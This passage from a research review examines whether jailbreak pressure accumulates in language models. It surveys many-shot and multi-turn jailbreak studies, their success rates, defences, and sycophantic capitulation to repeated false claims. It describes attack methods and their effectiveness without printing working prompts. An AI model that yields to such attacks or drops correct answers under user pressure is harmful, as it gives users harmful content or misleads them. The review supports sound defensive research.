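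In the fourth column of the table, doubling C moves every probability down one row, so the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. With a smaller exponent of 0.25, the attacker would need sixteen times as many. That may be enough protection if the context window is short. Reducing the exponent, as in the last column, lowers the probability far more at 256 examples, although it still rises slowly as examples are added.

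The researchers then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. C rose again and the exponent barely changed. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

A further test helps explain why. After enough of this training, examples of harmless replies no longer made harmless replies more likely, because the model already gave them by default. Examples of harmful replies still had their full effect. The training had changed the model's default behavior but had not stopped the model from picking up a different pattern from its context.

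In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) give a formula that separates the probability a model assigns to a behaviour before any examples (the prior) from how well it has learned that behaviour. They fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained the model to follow instructions. The training lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still made that behaviour likely. They suggest that developers may spend too little computation on this later training, relative to the original training, to change what the model has learned.

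More intensive training can change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on five artificial patterns, then trained them further to favour one. With enough further training, the models' knowledge of the other patterns also deteriorated. The finding that safety training doesn't change the exponent therefore applies to particular training runs, and a different method might do better.

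### Defences that did flatten it

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found one that did, at least for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, including ordinary chat and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested input cleaning, which removes the markers that let text in a user's message pass for the model's own earlier replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the replies were appropriate. The table shows the percentage that were judged appropriate for the longest attacks, which contained 28 examples for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others.

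| Test set | Original model | Input cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Training also changed the slope, which earlier work had failed to do. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to almost exactly zero, so adding examples no longer made the model more likely to produce them. On the first set of harmful requests, the curve still sloped downwards after training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would begin to fail on these requests at around 256 examples, which would need about four times its context window.

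Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success to training data that included attempts to get round the cleaning. Attack length is another possible reason. Anil's team trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples and tested with no more than 48. Their tests included new kinds of request but no attacks longer than those in training, so they don't show that the slope would stay flat for longer attacks.

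The training did not damage in-context learning in general. The model did as well as before on a puzzle that it could solve only by using examples. But in ordinary conversations, two judging models rated the original model's replies better in 53% of cases and the retrained model's better in about 20%.

Changing the prompt can make the attack less successful without any training. When Anil's team added warning text before and after a 205-example prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals at the start only reduced it to 54%.

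Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found a similar contrast. They added one example of a refused request to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that otherwise succeeded 63.5% of the time. The example reduced success to 58.0% when placed at the start of the context, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% after the final request, just before the model replied. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the example did not simply distract the model from its task.

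In these results, one refusal can cancel dozens of harmful replies, and its effect depends heavily on its position, which suggests that examples in a context don't have fixed weights. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training makes refusals unusually influential. That could explain the size of the effect, but not why position matters so much. Text near the end of the context apparently has much more influence than earlier text, so even a large accumulated influence can be easy to override.

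The same study has the most recent published figures on how success grows with the number of examples. The success rate against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were lower but also rose, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 examples. The rate against Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 examples. The exact rates are uncertain, because the paper also gives 39.5% as the rate against Qwen at 32 examples.

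None of these models is from 2026. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a success rate of zero for 256-example prompts on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model, so the test doesn't measure the model's own resistance. Nobody seems to have published the underlying probability curve for a leading 2026 model.

### From steady evidence to a sudden change of answer

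A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain why a model gives the same answer for dozens of examples and then switches. Bigelow and colleagues proposed an explanation in November 2025 and later presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about how it should answer: that it has a certain trait, such as narcissism, or that it doesn't.

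Bayes' rule gives the odds on the trait after the model has read some examples:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the examples if the trait applies ÷ probability if it does not)

Taking logarithms gives the sum introduced earlier. The starting log-odds are called the log prior odds, and the final log-odds are called the log posterior odds. If every example carried the same weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

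Models learn more slowly than that, so Bigelow and colleagues borrow the idea of diminishing returns from the power law. They assume that the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Adding up these shrinking contributions from the first example to the Nth gives a total that grows approximately as N^(1−α):

log posterior odds = log prior odds + γ × N^(1−α)

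The constant γ reflects how informative the examples are. To turn log-odds into a probability, the model uses

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log posterior odds))

This function is S-shaped and steepest at 50%, so evidence that grows steadily has little visible effect at first, then a large one, then little again.

Suppose a model's log prior odds are −6 and the evidence equals the square root of N (γ = 1, α = 0.5).

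| Examples (N) | Evidence (√N) | Log posterior odds | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |

Each row adds the same amount of evidence, but the first two steps together raise the probability by 12 percentage points, while each of the next two raises it by 38. If the model always gives its more probable answer, that answer stays the same through the first 35 examples even as the probability rises.

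The example that finally changes the answer adds very little of the evidence. The first example adds 1 to the log-odds, while the thirty-sixth adds about 0.08, a twelfth as much. Nine examples provide half of the necessary evidence, but the probability of the new answer is then still below 5%. Someone who looks for the cause of the new answer in the text just before it will find some of the weakest evidence in the context.

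The turning point comes where the evidence exactly offsets the prior:

turning point = (−log prior odds ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

If safety training lowered the log prior odds from −6 to −8, the turning point would move from 36 examples to 64. Halving the weight of every example instead would move it to 144. Only reducing that weight to zero, or limiting the total evidence, would remove the turning point. This matches experience with defences, where training that affects only the prior odds increases the number of examples needed to change the answer.

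How sudden the change looks depends partly on the graph's scale. Going from 12% to 88% takes 48 more examples, which is gradual. But graphs of many-shot prompting usually space the number of examples by doublings, and on that scale the change takes only two steps, from 16 to 32 and from 32 to 64. If a model always picks the more probable option, its visible answer changes abruptly whatever the scale.

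### The two exponents are different quantities

The letter α means different things in the two formulas, so its values are not comparable, even though Bigelow's team derived their formula with the help of the earlier power law. In the formula from Anil's team, α sets how fast the negative log-probability of a reply falls, and a larger value means faster learning. In the Bayesian formula from Bigelow's team, α is a discount on new evidence, so a larger value means that evidence builds up more slowly.

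The curves also have different shapes, so an exponent estimated with one formula can't be used in the other. In the power law, with α at 0.5 and K at zero, going from 16 examples to 64 halves the negative log-probability. In the worked example, α is also 0.5, but the same step reduces the negative log-probability from 2.1 to 0.13, a factor of about 17.

### How well the Bayesian curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. Three sets concerned psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two concerned moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" matched the trait for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model couldn't learn the pattern by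 always agreeing.

The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples, with 100 random sequences for each number. The researchers also used activation steering, which directly adjusts the model's internal activity, to make it lean towards or away from the trait. In their formula, steering shifts the log prior odds by a constant amount. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data was 0.98, averaged over the five sets, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Predicted and measured turning points correlated at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and at 0.91 for Qwen. The larger Llama model needed only a few examples to adopt a trait.

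The correlation of 0.98 comes from a fairly easy test. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it, but many of these were only slightly different from ones they had included, and the traits and numbers of examples were the same. The result therefore doesn't show that the formula could predict a model's answers after a hundred examples from its answers after ten. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and the model's answers to an individual prompt may change less regularly.

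Arora and colleagues ran a harder test with a related Bayesian formula. They fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve from their small artificial models and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had the smallest average error, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a plain power law and 0.081 for an ordinary S-shaped curve. But when they fitted the formulas to complete curves from seven real models, the average errors were nearly identical, between 0.160 and 0.168. They conclude that the data are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. Whether the learning is Bayesian matters little for detecting hidden accumulation, because all four formulas describe a gradual change beneath the visible answers.

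Some evidence also points to a gradual change inside the models. Chen's team recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they read the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. In a two-dimensional summary of that activity, the request moved progressively from the region of harmful requests to the region of harmless ones as the number of examples grew. The team interprets this shift as a temporary equivalent of training on the examples, but that interpretation relies on a mathematical approximation.

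### Saying the same thing again

Many-shot prompts contain different examples that all fit one pattern, whereas a persistent user often just repeats a claim. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied such repetition in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* by following a question in a prompt with many identical copies of an assertion about the answer. Some answers changed almost at once, some changed only after many copies, and others never changed.

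Hu and colleagues start their explanation from attention, the part of a model that combines information from earlier text by taking a weighted average. As identical copies fill the context, they dominate the average, so one more copy hardly changes it. Hu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions including an unlimited context window, the model's probabilities settle at a limit that depends on the question. If that limit favours the original answer, the model will keep giving that answer however many copies are added.

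In the worked example, the square root of N has no upper limit, so the answer must eventually change. If repetition could instead add at most 4 to the log-odds, a probability starting at log-odds of −6 would never exceed 12%. With a limit of 8, it would eventually pass 50%, and this late change would look the same as one produced by unlimited accumulation. Hu and colleagues say that repetition does not act as accumulating evidence, but a late change still means that the earlier copies had moved the model part of the way, even if the total effect of repetition is limited.

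Variety alone does not guarantee that influence keeps growing either. In Temkit's experiment, five one-sided verdicts on different items had as much effect as fifty. One possible reason is that a run of "no" verdicts on other items is weak evidence about the next item, whereas a hundred narcissistic answers are all evidence of the same trait.

Ordinary text is even less regular. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a story and, after every sentence, rates how happy or sad it is. The happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole and recovers when he rescues the creatures trapped there. Some passages provide much more evidence than others, so a formula that only counts sentences would not work. A long political book or a real argument is probably more like the story than like a list of uniform examples.

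### From demonstrations to arguments

Many-shot prompting shows that influence can build up before the model's answer changes, but it differs from persuasion. A hundred narcissistic answers demonstrate a pattern for the model to continue, but give it no reason to think that narcissism is good. Someone trying to persuade the model that copper bracelets relieve arthritis would normally offer reasons, which can be weak or contradict one another. The model may also respond to those reasons.

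The examples also arrive in a single prompt, and the model writes only one reply after reading them all. Someone else wrote the earlier replies in the prompt, and all of them comply. In a real conversation where the model had refused eight times, the context would instead contain those eight refusals.

If in-context learning works on any pattern, those refusals are examples too. Each push would then add evidence for the target answer and each refusal would add evidence against it, so the total might rise, fall or stay level. The strong effect of a single refusal just before the reply suggests that the latest one could matter a great deal. Along with differences between questions, this may partly explain why the hazard so often falls after the first push. It also means that a turning point from a many-shot experiment can't be used to predict the turn at which a resisting model will give way.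 Interactive jailbreaks, in which the attacker responds to each refusal, need their own analysis.

In the formula, the probability rises only when the model receives new material, so a turning point is not a delay or a sleeper effect. In the worked example, the model changes its answer at the thirty-sixth example because it has received 36 examples. If the user stopped at 30 and talked about gardening, the probability would not pass 50%.

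Experiments with real persuasion hint at a similar hidden shift. InternVL3-8B became less confident in correct answers that it continued to give, though the experiment had no neutral control. Huang and colleagues compared answers that changed early, late or never during up to four persuasive messages. Confidence stayed higher for longer in answers that changed at the third or fourth message than in those that changed early, which the researchers interpret as gradual erosion. The same pattern would also fit a model that stayed confident and then suddenly changed its answer.

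Low initial confidence did not always mean weak resistance to persuasion. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the answers that never changed began with an average confidence of 2.85, compared with 3.59 to 4.01 for those that did change.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can become less confident in its original answer without moving towards the one the user wants (the target answer). *Beyond Sycophancy* distinguishes these cases with a transfer ratio, which divides the average gain in the target answer's probability by the average change in the original answer's. Suppose the original answer falls from 90% to 60%. If the target rises from 2% to 30%, the ratio is 0.93, and nearly all the lost probability has gone to the target. If the target rises only to 5%, the ratio is 0.1, and most of the lost probability has gone to other answers.

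## Do multi-turn jailbreaks show accumulation or repeated attempts?

A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of messages that leads a model to a harmful reply it would refuse to give if asked outright. Such conversations often succeed where single prompts fail, and many researchers take this as a sign that the earlier turns gradually weaken the model's resistance.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist jailbreaks. Single-turn attacks had succeeded against this model 3.8% of the time on average in the earlier work, while Crescendo, an automated multi-turn method, succeeded 54.2% of the time.

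But each multi-turn attack could last ten turns and backtrack ten times, which gave it about twenty chances at a harmful reply. Twenty independent chances of 3.8% each would succeed 54% of the time (1 − 0.962²⁰), so the extra chances could in principle account for the whole difference. The close match between 54% and the multi-turn success rate is a coincidence, because the two figures come from different requests and the early turns of a conversation are rarely full attempts. Still, the gap is weak evidence of accumulation because the multi-turn attacks had so many more tries.

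### Four explanations for the same success rate

| Explanation | What changes during the conversation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Each turn makes the model more likely to give the harmful reply | The same final message works more often after the earlier turns than after neutral ones |
| More attempts | Only the number of chances | The same number of tries in fresh contexts works equally often |
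| An attacker who adapts | The attacker learns from refusals and writes better messages | The final message also works in a fresh context |
| A split request | The harmful content is spread over turns that each look harmless | The model still refuses the whole request when someone makes it openly |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same conversation. Adaptation is easy to mistake for accumulation because later messages work better than earlier ones in both cases. With adaptation, though, the attacker learns from the refusals and could use those lessons in a new conversation with a model that has seen none of them.

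A harmful request split across turns is harder to distinguish from accumulation, because both depend on the earlier turns. One test would be to make the full request openly after each turn, in a separate copy of the conversation. If the earlier turns are making the model more willing to comply, it should agree to the open request more often as the conversation continues. If the attacker has only split the request, the model should keep refusing the open version, because splitting hides the harmful content but doesn't make the model more willing to provide it. None of the studies discussed here seems to report this test.

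### How far resampling goes

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal numbers of tries can distort a comparison. A 2023 paper reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but it used the best of 392 replies for the new method and a single reply for the old one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

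Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 plain requests 50 times, without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies vary widely. Their judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. Another team had tested the same model on these requests and found a success rate of 31% with one plain try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different judges.

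The 83% probably overstates the real harm. Many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless, and only one in ten in the political activities category clearly broke the policy it was supposed to test. Resampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, just as a long conversation does.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the resampling argument to conversations in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*. They ran automated multi-turn jailbreaks on versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests with an automated grader. Once they accounted for what an attacker can learn from refusals, the multi-turn attacks did about as well as repeated single-turn attempts.

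This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need a long conversation to reach such success rates. It is weaker evidence that nothing accumulates, because very different processes can produce nearly the same overall success rate. Ten separate attempts with a 10% chance each will succeed at least once 65% of the time. If the chance instead starts at 1% and rises by two points per turn, reaching 19% at the tenth, the attacker will succeed 66% of the time. The second case involves strong accumulation, but detecting it requires the success rate at each turn (the hazard).

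The result also depends on how well the automated attacker uses a conversation. If it uses the earlier turns badly, a conversation will look no better than a series of separate attempts. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) counted every query to the target model. They found that whether single-turn or multi-turn tests found more failures depended on the task and the model.

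### MultiBreak: one try each, after unequal preparation

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that additional turns make attacks more effective. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful requests. They compared these scripts with single-turn prompts that another model generated for the same requests, trying each script and prompt once. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In one of the categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by 44.8%.

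The multi-turn conversations and single-turn prompts got equal attempts in this final test, but they don't appear to have been selected the same way. While building the benchmark, Song and colleagues kept a newly generated conversation only if it had succeeded in at least 75% of its trials across several models and judges. They describe no such selection for the single-turn prompts. The 44.8% figure is also weaker evidence because they chose the categories with the lowest single-turn scores, some of which were probably low by chance, and matched prompts by category instead of by request.

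A smaller test in the same paper is more informative. Song and colleagues used their trained generators to turn 50 new requests into conversations, apparently without keeping only the successful ones. The table gives the percentage that succeeded on one try.

| Model | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
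| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The multi-turn advantage here is between 3 and 13 percentage points. Going beyond six turns raised success by one or two points for two of the models and lowered it by six points for the third, so there is little sign of steady accumulation. The single-prompt figures are imprecise because they represent only four to seven successes out of 50. Some of the multi-turn advantage may also be due to better writing, since the single prompts came unchanged from an existing dataset, while generators trained on successful jailbreaks wrote the conversations.

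Repeating a conversation from the start raised the attack's success rate much more than lengthening it did. On the full benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the rate against the DeepSeek model rose from 26.6% with one try to 66.5% with five and 77.9% with ten. The measured rate also depended on the judge, and with Llama Guard it was 83.3% for one try.

### MT-JailBench: budget, judge and prompt quality

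*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful accounting of attempts. The study ran five multi-turn methods on the same 159 harmful requests, under two budgets. With the generous budget, each method used its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target model. With the tight budget, each method had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing. The study also compared the verdict of each method's own judge with a stricter rule requiring three judges to agree. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5, in per cent.

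| Method | Generous budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo does better than CoA when the budget and judge are controlled, although CoA appears more than three times as effective in the first column. The budget makes the larger difference for ActorBreaker, while FITD loses most of its apparent success when the other judges have to agree. Crescendo's success rate changed by no more than about five points between the two budgets on any of the four models tested, so its success doesn't depend on having more than ten exchanges.

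Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced one component at a time to separate the effects of prompt quality and attack policy. The component that writes the messages made the most difference. Rules for revising failed messages and for deciding when to continue, retry or stop had moderate effects. The two methods that did best overall both write each message based on the conversation so far, and the researchers suggest that this explains their advantage. If so, the advantage comes at least partly from the attacker adapting to the model's replies.

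They also compared two ways of using many complete runs. One repeated a single general approach with random variation, and the other went through a prepared set of approaches. Both eventually reached similar success rates, so plain resampling is competitive even among multi-turn methods.

The tight budget limits all five methods to the same number of attempts, but *MT-JailBench* has no single-turn condition. It therefore shows how much success depends on the search budget, not whether ten exchanges in one conversation achieve more than ten separate prompts.

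### What happens when the earlier turns are gone?

A more direct test for accumulation removes the early part of a successful conversation. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran this test on conversations of up to five turns. They deleted the attacker's earliest messages, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, and let the model write new replies. They recorded the shortest sequence that did as well as the original.

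On average, about half of the messages were enough for the jailbreak to succeed. Among two-turn successes, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. This pattern, which adaptation predicts, suggests that attackers often need the early turns to find messages that work, but that those messages don't always depend on the model having seen the early turns.

Resampling complicates this experiment as well. Wei and colleagues tested each shortened version once and kept the shortest that worked, so every version was another chance to succeed. Suppose that the length of the history made no difference, every rerun had a 20% chance of success, and they left out conversations in which no rerun worked. The average share of messages needed would then be 72% for two-turn conversations and 51% for five-turn ones. For one of the two attack methods they tested, the reported averages are 73%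 and 51%, about what one would expect if history were irrelevant and success largely a matter of luck. This doesn't prove that history is irrelevant, because a mixture of conversations that need all their turns and others that need only the last could give the same averages. Running each version repeatedly, as Wei and colleagues suggest, would help distinguish these cases.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) made a similar comparison with attempts written by people. Participants in a public competition tried to get an AI payment agent to send money against its rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attempts on 14 models, using either the participant's last message alone or the full sequence. The full sequence made one family of attempts much more successful but didn't help most of the others. The lack of benefit for most families is informative because the comparison favours the full sequence.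 It gives the model more turns in which to make a forbidden payment, and a message written for the end of a conversation may make little sense alone.

Dialogue history seems to matter in some cases. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) removed the history in an experiment on Llama-3-8B, leaving only repeated single-turn queries, and concluded that failures depend on the history.

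Bullwinkel and colleagues examined how earlier turns affect a model's internal activity. They took five successful jailbreak conversations and varied how many of the preceding turns the model saw before the same final harmful reply. They used a classifier to test whether the model's internal activity during that reply was more like its activity for harmful or for harmless text. As they included more turns, the activity tended to look more like that for harmless text, and the sharpest change usually came with the first added turn.

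This could be accumulation, but the experiment had no control with neutral turns of equal length. The researchers also trained the classifier only on single exchanges, so it may have been responding to some other difference between those and longer conversations. When they put the whole conversation into a single user message, the internal activity was nearly the same and the jailbreak generally still worked.

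*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that multi-turn jailbreak attempts often still work when researchers rewrite them as a single prompt. The effect therefore doesn't require a delay, or a model that gives in gradually over several replies. It may still require several pieces of text that add up within the prompt, as the examples do in many-shot prompting. These results also don't show that order is unimportant. Testing that would require shuffling the messages, and Bullwinkel and colleagues kept them in their original order.

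### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

On this evidence, extra attempts and better-written messages explain much of the multi-turn advantage, while some kinds of attempt do depend on their history. None of these studies controls for every explanation at once. A comparison that did would hold the following fixed:

- **The requests and the selection.** Both sides should start from the same requests. If experimenters keep only the conversations that worked in earlier trials, they should select single prompts in the same way and then test both on new requests.
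- **The number of replies.** The fair rival to a ten-turn conversation is ten single prompts in fresh contexts. The count should include the queries used to find the messages, as it does in the work by Huang and colleagues.
- **What the attacker knows.** The single-turn attacker should also see each refusal and be able to rewrite the request, while the model starts afresh every time.
- **The judge and the scoring rule.** Counting success at any turn gives a long conversation more chances than counting only the last reply. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, switching from the last turn to any turn marked another 13.5% of the criteria as met. It also lowered agreement with clinicians, whose instructions were to grade the last turn, from 91.2% to 83.2%.
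- **The final message and the amount of text before it.** The same final message should follow the original turns in some runs and neutral turns of equal length in others.

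## After the pressure stops, does its influence fade, last or grow?

Most of the experiments described so far measured a model's answer while someone was still pushing, or immediately afterwards. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured it later, one after the user withdrew the claim and the other after the conversation moved on to unrelated exchanges. The influence of the pushes usually shrinks, but in some models much of it lasts for as long as the pushes stay in the context. Neither study shows clear growth, but neither was a fair test for a sleeper effect.

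### A user who takes the claim back

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested seven models that are small by current standards (1.5 to 14 billion weights) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Half came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and half from MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects. The user pushed three times for the same wrong answer, and the model replied each time. The user said first that the answer "might be" right, then that they were "pretty sure", and finally that it was "definitely" correct. Next, the user suggested that the model "maybe ignore" the earlier preference, and then told it to reset the conversation and answer only from factual knowledge.

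The main measure compares the result with a clean context, which contains the question but no pushes:

gap = probability of the pushed answer after the attempt at recovery − probability of that answer in a clean context

Shnaidman read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so random sampling did not contribute to the gap. On TruthfulQA, the pushed answer's average probability across the seven models was 0.11 in a clean context, 0.79 after the third push and 0.29 after the reset. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.09, 0.90 and 0.52. The reset undid about three quarters of the shift on TruthfulQA but slightly less than half on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the remaining gap for each model.

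| Model | Gap on TruthfulQA | Gap on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |

The models answered fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly even in a clean context, so on many of them they had no correct answer to return to. That explains only part of the gap. Among the questions each model answered correctly in a clean context, Mistral-7B got 80% wrong after the pushes and the reset, and Qwen2.5-14B got 31% wrong.

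Shnaidman compared the plain reset with seven other ways of restoring the original behaviour. He counted a model as restored on a benchmark only if the average gap was within 0.025 of zero, accuracy was at most one percentage point below its clean level, and three other measures of the answer probabilities were close to normal.

| What follows the pushes | Are the pushes still in the context? | Pairs restored, of 14 |
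|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a reset | Yes | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | Yes | 2 |
| A system message says to ignore unsupported claims | Yes | 2 |
| The user tells the model to verify the answer first | Yes | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | No | 11 |
| A fresh statement of the task excludes the user's claims | No | 12 |
| Only the final reset request remains | No | 14 |
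| Only the original question remains | No | 14 |

The counts exaggerate a real contrast. Qwen2.5-7B fails the standard on TruthfulQA despite a gap of only 0.011, because its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.6%. Deleting everything but the question was bound to succeed, because the remaining prompt is identical to the clean one. The neutral summary is more informative. It mentions that the conversation covered some answer options but doesn't repeat the wrong answer, and it restored most pairs.

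The request to verify the answer was also a weak form of self-checking, because the model had to verify "internally" and reply with a single letter, without reasoning in writing. A model that could work through the question might recover more often, as the reasoning models in Yang's experiment did on hard puzzles.

Several controls support the view that the pushes themselves cause the gap. A neutral conversation of the same length left a gap of −0.007. In another test, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shnaidman shuffled the answer letters after the pushes. The model chose the pushed answer's old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it still chose the text of that answer in 55% of TruthfulQA cases and 60% of MMLU-Pro cases. This means it was following the content of the claim and not just repeating a letter.

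### Removing the pushes one at a time

Shnaidman then removed the pushes from five pairs with large gaps in steps, starting with the strongest, but kept the final reset request throughout.

| Pushes left in the context | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.462 | 0.308 to 0.617 |
| "Might be" and "pretty sure" | 0.408 | 0.257 to 0.558 |
| "Might be" only | 0.278 | 0.151 to 0.404 |
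| None | 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.011 |

The gap shrank at every step in all five pairs, so the influence that survives a reset accumulates over pushes, though most of it comes early. Read from the bottom up, the table shows that the hedged first push adds 0.277, the second 0.130 and the third only 0.054, although the wording gets stronger each time. The first push, a single "might be" that the user has since withdrawn, accounts for 60% of the final gap. The results for these five pairs resemble those from the experiment on photographs, where one early persuasive paragraph followed by neutral text had most of the effect of four.

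The history contains the model's own wrong answers as well as the user's pushes. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate a lasting effect of the user's claim from the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

### When a retraction removes too much

Models can also overreact to a withdrawal. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open-weight models a simple selection task. Candidate B had priority, and the rule was to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody had priority. All the models chose B, and the user then withdrew the statement that B had priority.

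In half of the cases B also had the highest score, so the models should have kept B as their answer, but they did so only 46.7% of the time. When another candidate had the highest score, they switched correctly 93.1% of the time. Many models apparently treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. Brief written reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, while explicit instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less.

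The pattern was similar on two tests of logical inference, but on a test of tracking events in a story, the models were slightly better at keeping an answer than at changing it. A retraction can therefore leave too much influence or remove too much, depending on the task. The difference may arise because the withdrawal in this task names the candidate, whereas Shnaidman's user says only that "my previous claim" was incorrect, but neither study tests this explanation.

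New evidence works better than a bare retraction, at least when the evidence is decisive. Shnaidman kept the pushes in the context and added a block of text labelled as trusted evidence. Average accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after an ordinary reset, and the pushed answer became less likely than in a clean context. But the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, and the models' accuracy without any pushes was about 0.52, so the added text both cancelled the pressure and supplied correct answers to questions the models got wrong without it.

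### Continuing from the first wrong answer

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) begins at the moment a model adopts a false answer, which is where Shnaidman's measurements are hardest to interpret. The researchers used only short factual questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. The user then pushed for a false answer up to four times, with a contradiction, a confident assertion, an insistent repetition and an appeal to a trusted reference. When the model first gave the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several copies.

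In one copy, the user asked the model to set the earlier claims aside and answer again. In another, the model received the question in a fresh context. The table shows five of the eight small models that the researchers ran on their own computers.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Correct afterwards, history kept | Correct in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 300 of 313 | 8.0% | 89.0% |
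| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62 of 67 | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 87 of 97 | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 199 of 241 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 159 of 287 | 89.9% | 95.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B and the 7B DeepSeek model gave way about equally often, but Llama rarely recovered while the DeepSeek model always did. So how easily a model gives way is a poor guide to how long the influence lasts. The two requests also used different wording, so the last two columns do not isolate the effect of the history.

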